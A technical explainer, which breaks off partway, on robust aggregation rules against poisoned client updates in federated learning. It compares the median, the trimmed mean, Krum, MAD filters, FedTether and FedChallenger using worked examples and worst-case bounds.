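# Coordinate-wise median and median-absolute-deviation filtering against poisoned updates in federated learning

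## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the rules for combining them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. The clients that hold the data may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the changes and applies the result to the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and introduced its standard form, in which the server averages the clients' changes, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They left clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates" outside the scope of their work.

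A single extreme value can shift an average by any amount. Two simple remedies come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data is bad. For each parameter, the server can take the median of the clients' values, or it can discard values that lie too many median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median and average the rest. The best-known alternatives are the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of extreme values before averaging, and Krum, which keeps the single client update that lies closest to its neighbours.

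### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps. The server first selects some of the eligible clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. It then sends them the current parameters and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the model's error on a batch of examples. The server then collects and aggregates the results. Finally, it applies the aggregate to the shared model, and the next round begins.

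In the fourth step, client i sends its update, a vector Vᵢ of d numbers, one for each parameter of the model. Each entry of the vector is called a coordinate. Even a small network can have more than a million coordinates in its update, as did one of the digit-recognition models in McMahan and colleagues' experiments, which had 1,663,370 parameters.

The aggregation rule is the function that combines all the updates into one. McMahan and colleagues' rule, FedAvg, weights each client's update by the amount of data the client holds. If client i holds sᵢ data points and the clients in the round hold S in total, FedAvg outputs the sum of (sᵢ/S)Vᵢ over those clients. Ten years later, *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) still describes it as the most widely deployed rule.

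The server receives Vᵢ but not the data behind it. Federated learning is designed this way to keep that data private, since it may include everything a person types on a phone, even passwords. But this also means the server can't inspect the training data for bad examples. Avent and colleagues point out that the usual methods for cleaning a poisoned training set need either the clients' data or a trustworthy sample that resembles it, and a federated server may have neither. Without them, it must judge the clients only by the n vectors they send.

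### How bad updates arrive

Many bad updates involve no attacker. In *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the paper that introduced Krum, Blanchard and colleagues list software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets alongside deliberate attacks. Malkani's *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) gives the hospital examples of a miscalibrated imaging pipeline, a label-coding mistake at one site and failing hardware. Avent and colleagues expect such faults to be less damaging but more frequent than attacks.

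An attacker can poison either a client's data or the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the client's dataset, for instance by changing labels, and the client then trains on it as instructed. In update poisoning, the attacker controls what the client sends, so the training program no longer constrains the update. Update poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can, since poisoned data reach the server only as an altered update. It is less clear whether the reverse holds. In 2019 Avent and colleagues conjectured that update poisoning is strictly stronger, but knew of no formal result. However, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, cite two papers that suggest an equivalence between the two kinds of attack.

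Some attackers want the model to perform badly on all inputs, while others want a backdoor, which makes the model fail on a few chosen inputs but leaves its accuracy otherwise intact. Robust aggregation rules mainly address the first kind of attack, and Avent and colleagues warn that such defences often fail against backdoors.

### The threat model

Most proofs about these rules assume that up to f of the n clients in a round are malicious and can send any vectors. The literature calls such clients Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on unreliable computers, and the term covers broken machines as well as hostile ones. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the malicious clients know the aggregation rule and every honest update in the round, and they choose their vectors together. The server is honest and knows at most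 how many clients are malicious, not which ones. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) allows the set of malicious clients to change from one round to the next.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker who controls a client can read the model's parameters, because every selected client receives the current model. Assuming that the attacker also knows what all the honest clients are about to send is generous, since that is much harder to learn. The generous assumption is still useful because a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against any weaker one, including one who can only poison data. However, Avent and colleagues acknowledge that a rule built for the worst case may be a poor fit for a milder one, where a more specific defence could do better.

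The malicious fraction ε = f/n is defined for a given round, in which n clients take part and f of them are malicious. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes this point about devices that participate intermittently. If one client in ten is malicious across the whole population, a small sample may by chance contain far more than a tenth, and the combining rule has to tolerate the fraction in that sample.

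### Why no weighted average is safe

Blanchard and colleagues showed that a single malicious client defeats every rule of FedAvg's type. Take any rule that outputs F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where the weights λᵢ are fixed and none is zero, and let U be any vector whatever. If client n is malicious and sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

then the terms cancel and F = U.

A small weight doesn't protect the average, because a client with one per cent of the data can send numbers about a hundred times as large, and the rule doesn't limit their size. Giving that client a weight of zero would work, but the server would first have to know which client to exclude. The client must know the other updates to make the average exactly U, but it can move the average arbitrarily far without knowing them.

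Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) caution in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that malicious values of moderate size are hard to detect and can still reduce accuracy a good deal, so rejecting updates above a certain size is not enough. They also note that robustness alone is easy to achieve. A server that ignored every client and always output zero would be immune to attack, but it would learn nothing. A useful rule also has to stay close to what the honest clients would have produced by themselves.

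### Four rules

Yin and colleagues define the coordinate-wise median as the vector whose k-th entry is the ordinary median of the n values that the clients sent for parameter k. This is the middle value if n is odd and the average of the two middle values if n is even. The result may be a vector that no client sent. For example, if three clients send (1, 5), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the coordinate-wise median is (2, 3). The server can compute the median without an estimate of f.

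To compute the trimmed mean, the server fixes a fraction β below one half. In each coordinate it sorts the n values, removes the largest βn and the smallest βn, and averages the (1 − 2β)n that remain. Many implementations, including Malkani's, instead remove f values from each end. Either way, the server needs an estimate of the number of malicious clients, because β must be at least ε to remove every malicious value when they all fall on the same side. The clients whose values are removed differ from one coordinate to the next, so the rule never excludes a client outright.

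With few clients, the trimmed mean and the median can be the same. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) compares the two rules with four clients, trimming the highest and lowest values in each coordinate. The average of the two remaining values is also the median, and the two rules gave almost identical results.

Krum works on whole vectors. For each client i, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to Vᵢ in ordinary Euclidean distance and adds up the squared distances:

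score(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours j of i.

It then outputs the update with the lowest score, breaking ties in favour of the client with the smallest identifier, and discards the others. Blanchard and colleagues explain that the score includes only distances to near neighbours so that remote vectors have no influence. If it summed the squared distances to all the other updates, the server would always pick the update nearest the overall average. Two colluding clients could exploit this, with one shifting the average and the other submitting an update at the shifted average.

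Krum needs f as an input. The server can compute a score as long as each client has at least one neighbour to count, which requires n ≥ f + 3, but Blanchard and colleagues' proof of resilience requires n ≥ 2f + 3. Four hospitals that suspect one of them is sending poisoned updates can therefore run Krum, but the proof does not cover their case.

Multi-Krum averages several updates instead of keeping one, and the name covers two procedures. Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum, removing the winner, and repeating until they had m updates, provided that n − m > 2f + 2. Bareilles and colleagues give the definition now in general use, in which the server computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest. Setting m = 1 gives back Krum, and the usual choice is m = n − f. (Their score also counts one neighbour more than the 2017 formula, although they describe the two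 as equivalent.)

A published NeurIPS review from 2017 called the choice m = n − f "strongly omniscient" because it assumes that the server knows how many clients are malicious. The same objection applies to Krum and the trimmed mean, and it still applies in practice. In *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, from the federated-learning framework Flower, the operator has to supply the number of malicious clients as an argument.

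*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes coordinate-wise rules, which check individual dimensions for abnormal values, from distance-based rules such as Krum, which rely on the honest updates clustering together. Xie and colleagues constructed a case in which the corrupted values fall on different clients in different coordinates, as might happen if someone tampered with data in transit. The coordinate-wise median can still work as long as fewer than half the values in each coordinate are corrupt. Krum doesn't offer the same assurance, because it outputs one of the vectors it received, and every one of them may contain a corrupt entry.

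### Nine clients and one coordinate

To illustrate the rules on a single coordinate, suppose that seven honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and two malicious clients send 50 and 60. The value to recover is the honest mean, 7.3/7 ≈ 1.043.

The plain mean of all nine values is 117.3/9 = 13.03, ten times larger than any value an honest client sent. The median is the fifth value in order, 1.1. The trimmed mean drops the two lowest values, 0.8 and 0.9, and the two highest, 50 and 60, and averages the remaining five to get 1.12.

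For Krum with f = 2, each client has 9 − 2 − 2 = 5 neighbours. The five values nearest to either of the 1.0s are the other 1.0, then 0.9 and 1.1, then 0.8 and 1.2, so the score is 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10. The client at 1.1 scores 0.11 and the client at 1.3 scores 0.39. The client at 50 has only one neighbour near it, and its other four are honest values almost fifty units away, so it scores about 9,645. Krum outputs 1.0. Multi-Krum with m = 7 keeps the seven honest clients, which have the lowest scores, and returns their exact mean. The original repeated-selection version could not use m = 7, because its condition allows at most m = 2 when n = 9 and f = 2.

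| Rule | Needs f? | Works on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (FedAvg with equal data) | No | All values, linearly | 13.03 |
| Coordinate-wise median | No | Single coordinates | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, two off each end | Yes, or a fraction β | Single coordinates | 1.12 |
| Krum, f = 2 | Yes | Whole vectors | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, f = 2, m = 7 | Yes, and m | Whole vectors | 1.043 |

The ranking in the last column means little. The malicious values are extremely large, which favors Multi-Krum, and there is only one coordinate, so judging each coordinate separately is the same as judging whole vectors. In a real model, Krum adds up the distances over all d parameters before it compares clients.

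### The breakdown point

A standard measure of how much contamination an estimate can take is its finite-sample breakdown point. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define this as the smallest fraction k/n such that replacing k of the n values can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, one value is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. For the median it is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. With nine clients that is 5/9, so it takes five malicious values to move the median outside the range of the honest ones. Davies and Gather note that no estimate of location can have a higher breakdown point if adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate.

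A trimmed mean that removes b values from each end breaks down at (b + 1)/n, which is 3/9 in the example. Suppose a third client turns malicious and sends 70 instead of its honest 1.3. Trimming two values from each end now leaves 50 in the average, and the output jumps from 1.12 to 10.86, while the median stays at 1.1. The trimmed mean fails because f was guessed too low. The median avoids this problem because it trims everything but the middle.

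Weighting clients by the size of their data can reduce the number of malicious clients a median tolerates. Malkani studied median rules that weight each hospital by its number of patients' records, on a skin-lesion dataset where one of six centres holds 53.4 per cent of the training images. Because that centre has more than half the weight, the weighted median is whatever it sends. If it is malicious, it can break the rule alone, although an unweighted median of six clients should tolerate two malicious ones.

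A high breakdown point also rules out only unlimited damage, so malicious clients can still shift the median by a limited amount. In the example, the median of the seven honest values is 1.0, and the two malicious clients moved it to 1.1. They would have moved it just as far by sending 1.4 and 1.5, values that no one would think suspicious. An error of that size hardly matters in one coordinate, but such errors can add up across a model's many coordinates and over many rounds of training.

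### Where the rules came from

The median is much older than machine learning, but the theory that justifies using it dates from the second half of the twentieth century. Hampel introduced the breakdown point in 1968 and 1971, and Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983) introduced the finite-sample version. They were mostly concerned with gross errors in a dataset that one analyst could hold and inspect.

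Blanchard and colleagues brought the problem to distributed training in 2017 with a rule called Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. Earlier work on malicious participants in distributed optimisation had either handled only a single parameter or needed conditions that stochastic gradient descent does not meet.

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean followed in 2018. Yin and colleagues analysed both. Xie and colleagues studied the median under the name "marginal median" and also proposed averaging, in each coordinate, the n − f values nearest to the median. The MAD filter is similar, but it keeps the values within a cut-off distance of the median instead of a fixed number of them.

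In the Krum paper, Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest clients could draw fresh, independent gradient estimates in every round, and asked whether training would still settle where the gradient is small. Yin and colleagues instead gave each client a fixed set of s data points and asked how accurate the final model could be.

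## How a median-absolute-deviation filter rejects updates

The median uses little more than the order of the clients' values. A MAD filter keeps more information because it uses the median and the MAD only to decide which values to discard. It doesn't need an estimate of f, and it can keep nearly all the values when every client is honest.

### The MAD and the factor 1.4826

If M is the median of the values x₁, …, xₙ, then

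MAD = median of |x₁ − M|, …, |xₙ − M|.

The nine-client example had seven honest values from 0.8 to 1.3, malicious values of 50 and 60, and a median of 1.1. The distances from 1.1, in order, are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 48.9 and 58.9. The MAD is the fifth of these, 0.2. It would still be 0.2 if the malicious clients had sent values a thousand times larger.

For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation σ. Half of all normal values lie within 0.6745σ of the centre, because 0.6745 is the 75th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The MAD is therefore 0.6745σ, and the factor is 1/0.6745, or 1.4826. Some software omits it. Three unscaled MADs are only about two standard deviations, so a filter with that cutoff rejects 4.3 per cent of honest normal values instead of 0.27 per cent.

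In the example, the seven honest values have a standard deviation of 0.17 and a scaled MAD of 0.148. Adding the two malicious clients' values doubles the scaled MAD to 0.297, though two clients could not have made it arbitrarily large.

Rousseeuw (2019) explains in *Robust Statistics, Part 1* that a measure of spread can fail in two directions. It can grow without limit, so a filter lets everything through, or shrink to zero, so a filter rejects nearly everything. The MAD has a breakdown point of about 50 per cent, the highest possible for a measure that scales with the data. With nine clients, five malicious ones can make the MAD grow without limit. Four can make it zero by all copying one honest client's value, because five of the nine values are then equal.

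This robustness comes with lower precision. On normal data without outliers, the MAD is about 37 per cent as efficient as the standard deviation, so it needs about 2.7 times as many values to estimate σ equally well. In 1993, Rousseeuw and Croux proposed an alternative, Qn, based on the distances between pairs of values. Rousseeuw gives its efficiency as 82 per cent, with the same breakdown point as the MAD.

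### Choosing the cutoff

A more familiar rule rejects values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Leys, Ley and Klein (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, describe it as still common among researchers and recommend the MAD instead. Outliers inflate both the mean and the standard deviation, so the rule can miss them. In the example, the mean of all nine values is 13.03 and their standard deviation is 23.9. The client that sent 60 is therefore only 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule keeps both malicious values.

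A cutoff of three standard deviations from the mean could never have rejected an update from any of the nine clients. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) cites a proof that no value among n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 2.67 for nine clients and first exceeds 3 at eleven. The value 50, however, lies 165 scaled MADs from the median.

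Statisticians often call the MAD version a Hampel identifier, after Hampel, who introduced the breakdown point. The usual cutoffs are 2, 3 and 3.5 scaled MADs. The cutoff of 3 carries over from the standard-deviation rule. Oracle's product documentation page *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)*, for example, gives 3 as the default and warns that the method can flag values that are not really extreme.

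The cutoff of 3.5 comes from Iglewicz and Hoaglin. They define a modified Z-score, 0.6745(xᵢ − M)/MAD, which is the distance from the median in scaled MADs, and label a value an outlier if its score exceeds 3.5 in either direction. They based this cutoff on simulations of 10,000 normal samples at each of several sizes. With 40 values per sample, a cutoff of 3.22 flagged at least one value in 10 per cent of the samples. With ten values per sample, the cutoff had to be 3.41 for a rate of 10 per cent and 4.19 for 5 per cent. (Iglewicz and Hoaglin call these proportions of observations, but they only make sense as proportions of samples.) If the server knew σ exactly, fewer than 1 per cent of samples of ten would contain a value 3.41 standard deviations out. The rate is higher with the MAD because an MAD computed from ten values is so imprecise.

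### Values just inside the cutoff

Three scaled MADs come to 0.89 in the example, so the filter keeps values from 0.21 to 1.99. It discards 50 and 60 and averages the seven honest values. The result is the honest mean, 1.043, which is better than the median's 1.1.

If the two malicious clients send 1.9 instead, the median is still 1.1 and the MAD is still 0.2, so the filter accepts the same range of values and both malicious clients pass. The average of all nine values is then 11.1/9 = 1.233, compared with the median of 1.1. The filter is therefore most vulnerable to moderate values just inside the cutoff, while it rejects the huge values that would badly distort an ordinary average.

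A lower cutoff leaves less room for such values but rejects more honest ones:

| Cutoff, in scaled MADs | Honest normal values rejected | Values kept in the example | Highest mean two malicious clients can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.51 to 1.69 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.21 to 1.99 | 1.25 |
| 3.5 | 0.05% | 0.06 to 2.14 | 1.29 |

The second column assumes that the server knows the median and σ exactly. Even with the strictest of the three cutoffs, malicious clients can move the result further from the honest mean than they can move the median.

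The same is true with many clients. Suppose honest values are normally distributed and a fifth of the clients are malicious. The attackers can shift the median by at most 0.32σ, according to a formula that Rousseeuw gives for the largest possible shift. A similar calculation gives 0.89σ for a mean filtered at three scaled MADs. Attackers gain against the filtered mean by submitting values at the edge of the permitted range. These values also shift the median and inflate the MAD, which moves that edge further out.

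Running the filter again on the surviving updates tends to remove honest clients. In the example with malicious values of 50 and 60, a first pass with a cutoff of 2 removes both and keeps all seven honest values. The median then falls to 1.0 and the MAD to 0.1, so a second pass keeps only values from about 0.703 to 1.297 and removes the honest client at 1.3.

### Coordinates, layers or whole clients

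The filter described so far handles one coordinate, but an update has d of them, so the server must decide what to test. The most direct extension is to run the filter separately on each coordinate. The averages for two neighbouring parameters may then come from different sets of clients, as with a trimmed mean.

A server may prefer to exclude a suspicious client altogether. The obvious rule is to drop any client with a flagged coordinate, but it would drop everyone. At a cutoff of three standard deviations, each honest normal value has a 0.27 per cent chance of a false alarm. An honest client with a million parameters therefore has, on average,

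1,000,000 × 0.0027 = 2,700

flagged coordinates. This average does not depend on whether the coordinates are independent. If they are, the chance that an honest client has no flags at all is effectively zero.

With few clients, the filter flags even more honest coordinates because the MAD is less precise. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations, a cutoff of 3.41 flagged at least one value in a tenth of the samples of ten, or at least 1 per cent of all values. At that rate, an honest client with a million parameters would have at least 10,000 coordinates flagged. Raising the cutoff isn't much of a remedy, because it also lets through more extreme malicious values. Even with σ known exactly, the cutoff would have to be about 4.9 to reduce the average to one flag per honest client, and the filter would then accept malicious values almost five standard deviations out in every coordinate.

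The server can also reduce each client's update to a single number, such as its distance from the coordinate-wise median, and apply the MAD to those n numbers. It then makes n tests per round instead of n × d, so false alarms are manageable. However, a single number cannot show which coordinates of an update differ from the others, and this matters more as d grows.

Filtering by layer is a compromise between filtering by coordinate and using one distance for the whole model. A neural network's layers can differ greatly in how much their parameters change in a round, so a whole-model distance mostly reflects the layers that change most. Testing each layer separately avoids this, but the false-alarm problem returns in a milder form. If a model has 50 layers and the tests are independent, an honest client has a 13 per cent chance of being flagged at least once when each test has a 0.27 per cent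 false-alarm rate. In *FedChallenger*, Moyeen, Kaur and colleagues (2025) describe an existing layer-wise defence, FLGuardian, which compares clients' layers with one another and combines the results into a trust score. They object that comparing every pair of clients in every layer takes a lot of computation for large models.

### Rejecting or down-weighting

A filter with a hard cutoff gives each value a weight of one or zero, so a small difference near the cutoff can decide whether a value counts fully or not at all. A filter can instead reduce the weight gradually as a value's distance from the median increases.

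Rousseeuw describes two standard weight functions. If r is a value's distance from the centre in units of the estimated σ, Huber's function gives a weight of 1 up to some limit b and b/r beyond it. Tukey's bisquare gives (1 − r²/c²)² up to a limit c and zero beyond. In the full versions the server would repeatedly recompute the centre and the weights until they settled, but one step from the median is enough to show the difference. With b = 1.5 and c = 4.68, two of Rousseeuw's settings, the example gives:

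| Rule | Malicious clients send 50 and 60 | Both send 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| Reject beyond three scaled MADs | 1.043 | 1.233 |
| Huber weights, one step | 1.170 | 1.160 |
| Bisquare weights, one step | 1.045 | 1.144 |

Both gradual rules reduce the damage from the moderate values. Huber's rule never ignores a client entirely, because a value a hundred times further from the median gets a hundredth of the weight and so shifts the result about as much. The bisquare does ignore distant values, and in this small example they do almost no damage. Its drawback is that it also slightly reduces the weight of honest clients that are some distance from the median.

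### FedTether

*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) combines several of these choices. It tests whole clients, measures their spread with an MAD and reduces the weight of outliers gradually, but only after they pass a threshold. Al-Masri fixed the settings below for all the main experiments.

The server first subtracts the current model from the parameters each client returns, which gives the updates V₁, …, Vₙ. It then computes their coordinate-wise median M and the squared distance of each update from it:

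eᵢ = ‖Vᵢ − M‖².

Everything after this uses only the n squared distances. The server finds their median, med(e), and sets a scale

c = max(1.4826 × median of |eᵢ − med(e)|, 0.5 × med(e)) + 10⁻¹².

The first term is the scaled MAD of the squared distances, and the second is a floor, which stops the scale from collapsing when there are few clients. The tiny constant prevents division by zero. Each client's score is

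zᵢ = (eᵢ − med(e)) / c,

and the score determines a factor

gᵢ = exp(−2 × max(0, zᵢ − 3)).

A client with a score of 3 or less has a factor of exactly 1. Al-Masri calls this range the dead zone. Above 3, the factor falls to 0.14 at a score of 4 and 0.02 at 5. An update unusually close to the median has a negative score, so the rule never penalises it.

Finally, the server multiplies each factor by the client's number of data points sᵢ, divides by the total so that the weights add up to one, and adds the weighted average of the updates to the model. If no client leaves the dead zone, all the factors are 1 and the result is exactly FedAvg. Al-Masri emphasises this property most. In simulations with three kinds of attack, FedTether always ranked at or near the top.

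In the nine-client example, with equal amounts of data, the median squared distance is 0.04 and the scale is 0.044. The clients at 50 and 60 get almost no weight, and the output is 1.043. The same happens if both send 1.9, because squaring exaggerates their distance and gives them a score of 13.5. To stay in the dead zone, they must send at most about 1.52, which brings the output to 1.148. That is much better than the plain filter's 1.25 but still worse than the median.

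FedTether sets a floor on the scale at half the median squared distance, so it never penalises an update whose squared distance is below 2.5 times the median. If a million coordinates varied independently and honest clients had the same distribution, their squared distances would typically differ by only about 0.14 per cent. The floor would then be hundreds of times larger than the MAD, and FedTether would in effect penalise updates beyond a fixed multiple of the median squared distance. The MAD matters only when honest clients differ substantially in how far they lie from the median, as they may when their data differ.

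Al-Masri also tested an adaptive version, in which the multiplier 2 in the exponent varies between 0.2 and 4 depending on the highest score in the round. The two versions performed almost identically. In the adaptive version, however, one extreme client raises the penalty for all the others. An honest client with a score of 3.5 has a factor of 0.37 in the fixed version, but only about 0.14 in the adaptive version when a very distant attacker is present.

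An attacker who knows the rule might try to stay inside the dead zone. Al-Masri argues that the harm would be bounded, because such an update is no further from the median than an atypical honest one. This argument covers only a single attacker. Al-Masri leaves to future work any attackers who adapt to the rule or coordinate with one another, including those who shift the median itself. Inside the dead zone, a client's influence is proportional to the amount of data it has, so a malicious client could gain influence by overstating that amount, unless the server can check it.

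### FedChallenger

FedChallenger also uses the term MAD, but for a different quantity. Moyeen and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between every pair of clients' parameter vectors. This similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For each client, the server takes the differences between its similarities to the others and the median of all the similarities. The client's "MAD" is the median size of these differences, with no factor of 1.4826, and is high if the client is unusually similar or dissimilar to the rest.

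The server then adds the variance of these n numbers to their median. If no client exceeds this threshold, the server assumes there is no attack and keeps everyone. Otherwise it keeps the m clients with the lowest MADs and averages them, where

m = ⌊n × median / (median + variance)⌋.

The advantage over a trimmed mean is that the number of clients removed adapts to the data. But the threshold adds a variance, which is a squared quantity, to a median, which isn't, so the result depends heavily on the scale of the MADs. Suppose five honest clients have MADs of 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. Their variance is about 0.0001, so the threshold is 0.0501. Two clients exceed it, so the server detects an attack, and the formula gives m = 4, which drops an honest client for being very slightly unusual. Moyeen and colleagues write that the pruning removes no one when there is no attack, but the formula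 doesn't guarantee this.

When the server keeps every client, it also adjusts each client's parameters by adding a multiple of their difference from the element-wise median. For clients with positive similarity, this moves the parameters further from the median, whereas a robust rule normally moves them closer.

Cosine similarity depends only on direction. Moyeen and colleagues count this as a strength, but it means the filter can't detect a vector whose only fault is that it is far too long, so other parts of the system have to. Before training, the server asks each device for details such as its processor speed, its memory and hashes of randomly chosen data points, and later checks whether the answers have changed. After averaging, it computes the new model's loss and discards the result if the loss is too high.

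When Moyeen and colleagues replaced the parameters of 40 per cent of clients with random noise, FedChallenger's accuracy was 24.85 percentage points higher than the trimmed mean's on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. In their ablation study, they varied the share of compromised devices, the batch size and the learning rate but never switched off the MAD filter, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the filter and how much from FedChallenger's other layers.

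### Filters around the median without an MAD

Some rules measure distance from a median without measuring spread. The simplest, from Xie and colleagues, averages the n − f values nearest the median. It has no scale estimate that can shrink to zero or grow without bound, but the server has to supply f, and the rule discards f values per coordinate even when every client is honest. On the nine clients with f = 2, it gives 1.043 whether the malicious values are 50 and 60 or both 1.9, because in either case they are the two furthest from the median.

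RFA, which Al-Masri describes as the method most similar to FedTether, uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The server finds it by repeatedly averaging the updates, giving less weight to those farther from the current estimate. RFA needs neither f nor a cutoff. Al-Masri objects that RFA always applies this weighting, so honest clients with distant updates lose influence even when there is no attack.

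The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, can also replace the MAD as the measure of spread. Moyeen and colleagues describe a defence called TDF-PAD that uses it to sort clients into poisoned, benign and ambiguous, and then examines the ambiguous ones further. The interquartile range is as precise as the MAD on normally distributed data, but its breakdown point is only 25 per cent. A defence that relies on it could fail when a quarter of the clients are malicious, whereas the MAD would still be bounded.

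### When the filter itself fails

If more than half the values in a coordinate are identical, the MAD is zero. The permitted range then shrinks to a single point, and the filter rejects every other value, however close. This can happen without an attacker. In a language model, some parameters belong to particular words, and a client whose data never contain a word may send exactly zero for its parameters. Suppose six clients send 0 and three, whose users type the word, send 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The median and the MAD are both 0, so the filter discards the three informative values and returns 0. The plain mean would be 0.17. The coordinate-wise median also returns 0, so the filter loses its intended advantage over the median. Rounding updates to a few possible values before sending them can cause the same problem.

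A floor under the MAD prevents the collapse, but the server has to choose its size. A floor that is too low has little effect, while one that is too high lets malicious clients deviate further in coordinates where the honest clients agree. FedTether ties the floor to the median squared distance, so the server doesn't have to choose an absolute size. FedTether's scale can still collapse if more than half the clients send identical updates, but that is much less likely than a tie in one coordinate.

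Skewed data cause a different problem, because the filter allows the same distance on both sides of the median. If honest values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has a long right tail, the median is 0.69, the scaled MAD is 0.71, and the upper limit at three scaled MADs is 2.83. About 5.9 per cent of honest values lie above this limit and none lie below the lower one, so the filtered mean is about 0.82, or 18 per cent too low. The median is 31 per cent too low. Rousseeuw shows a similar problem with lengths of hospital stays, where a standard outlier rule flags many long stays and a version that adjusts for skewness flags far fewer. The squared distances that FedTether uses are also skewed to the right, although its wide dead zone leaves more room for them.

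A MAD filter needs enough clients to estimate the normal spread of values. With two clients, both values are equally far from the median, so the filter can never reject either. With three, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring values, and the filter rejects the client farthest from the median whenever the larger gap is more than 4.45 times the smaller. If three honest hospitals filtered each coordinate separately and their values were normally distributed, they would discard an honest value in about 33 per cent of coordinates.

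## Worst-case proofs: how far a minority can move each rule

A worst-case proof bounds the damage malicious clients can do whatever values they send, even if they choose those values after seeing every honest update. For the median and the trimmed mean, the proof is mostly counting.

### Rank bounds

Take one coordinate, let n be odd, and sort the n − f honest values as u(1) ≤ u(2) ≤ … ≤ u(n − f). The median of all n values has rank k = (n + 1)/2. At most f of the k lowest values are malicious, so at least k − f of them are honest, and none of these exceeds the median. The median is therefore at least u(k − f). Counting down from the highest value in the same way shows that it is at most u(k):

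u(k − f) ≤ median ≤ u(k).

Both ranks exist as long as f is below n/2. The median of the honest values alone is halfway between them, so f malicious clients can shift the median by at most f/2 ranks in either direction. They reach this limit if they all send very high values or all send very low ones. When n is even, the median's lower bound is the average of u(n/2 − f) and u(n/2 − f + 1), and its upper bound is the average of u(n/2) and u(n/2 + 1).

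In the nine-client example, k = 5 and f = 2, so the median stays between the third and fifth honest values, 1.0 and 1.1, whatever the two malicious clients send.

By the same count, the j-th lowest of all the values lies between u(j − f) and u(j), where both exist. A trimmed mean that removes f values from each end averages ranks f + 1 to n − f, so it lies between the mean of the n − 2f lowest honest values and the mean of the n − 2f highest. In the example, n − 2f is five, and these two means are 0.96 and 1.12. The trimmed mean can therefore differ from the honest mean of 1.043 by at most 0.083, and the median by at most 0.057.

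These limits apply to each coordinate separately. *AKSEL*, by Boussetta, El-Mhamdi and colleagues, points out that the coordinate-wise median can still lie outside the convex hull of the honest vectors. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), but the entries of every update, and of any weighted average of the updates, sum to 1.

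### The limit for a MAD filter

A MAD filter averages the values within a fixed number of scaled MADs of the median, so its error is bounded if the median and the MAD are bounded. The rank bound limits the median. It also applies to the values' distances from the median, so with n odd, the MAD is at most the k-th smallest honest distance. The filter's output, like the median, is therefore bounded whenever f is below n/2.

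With a cutoff of three scaled MADs, however, the two malicious clients in the example can move the filtered mean to anywhere between 0.84 and 1.25, a range about four times as wide as the median's.

With more malicious clients, though still a minority, the filtered mean can fall outside the range of honest values, which the median never does. Suppose five honest clients send 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four malicious clients all send 2.17. The median and the MAD are both 0.4, so the filter accepts everything up to 2.18. It averages all nine values and returns 1.08, more than twice the largest honest value.

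*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves a robustness guarantee for six rules, none of which is a MAD filter. The most similar rule averages the n − f values nearest the median, and Xie and colleagues had already given a proof for it. Let R be the distance from the median to the farthest honest value. All n − f honest values lie within R of the median, so the n − f nearest values do too, and so does their average.

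That argument doesn't carry over to a MAD filter, because the filter's cutoff can be larger than R. In the last example, R is 0.4 and the cutoff is 1.78. A related rule, Aksel, accepts or rejects whole clients, using the median and squared distances to choose which updates to average. Boussetta and colleagues prove a resilience guarantee for Aksel whenever n > 2f.

### Why a malicious update cannot win Krum from far away

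Krum outputs one client's update, and the difficult case is when that update is malicious. Blanchard and colleagues handle that case by comparing scores.

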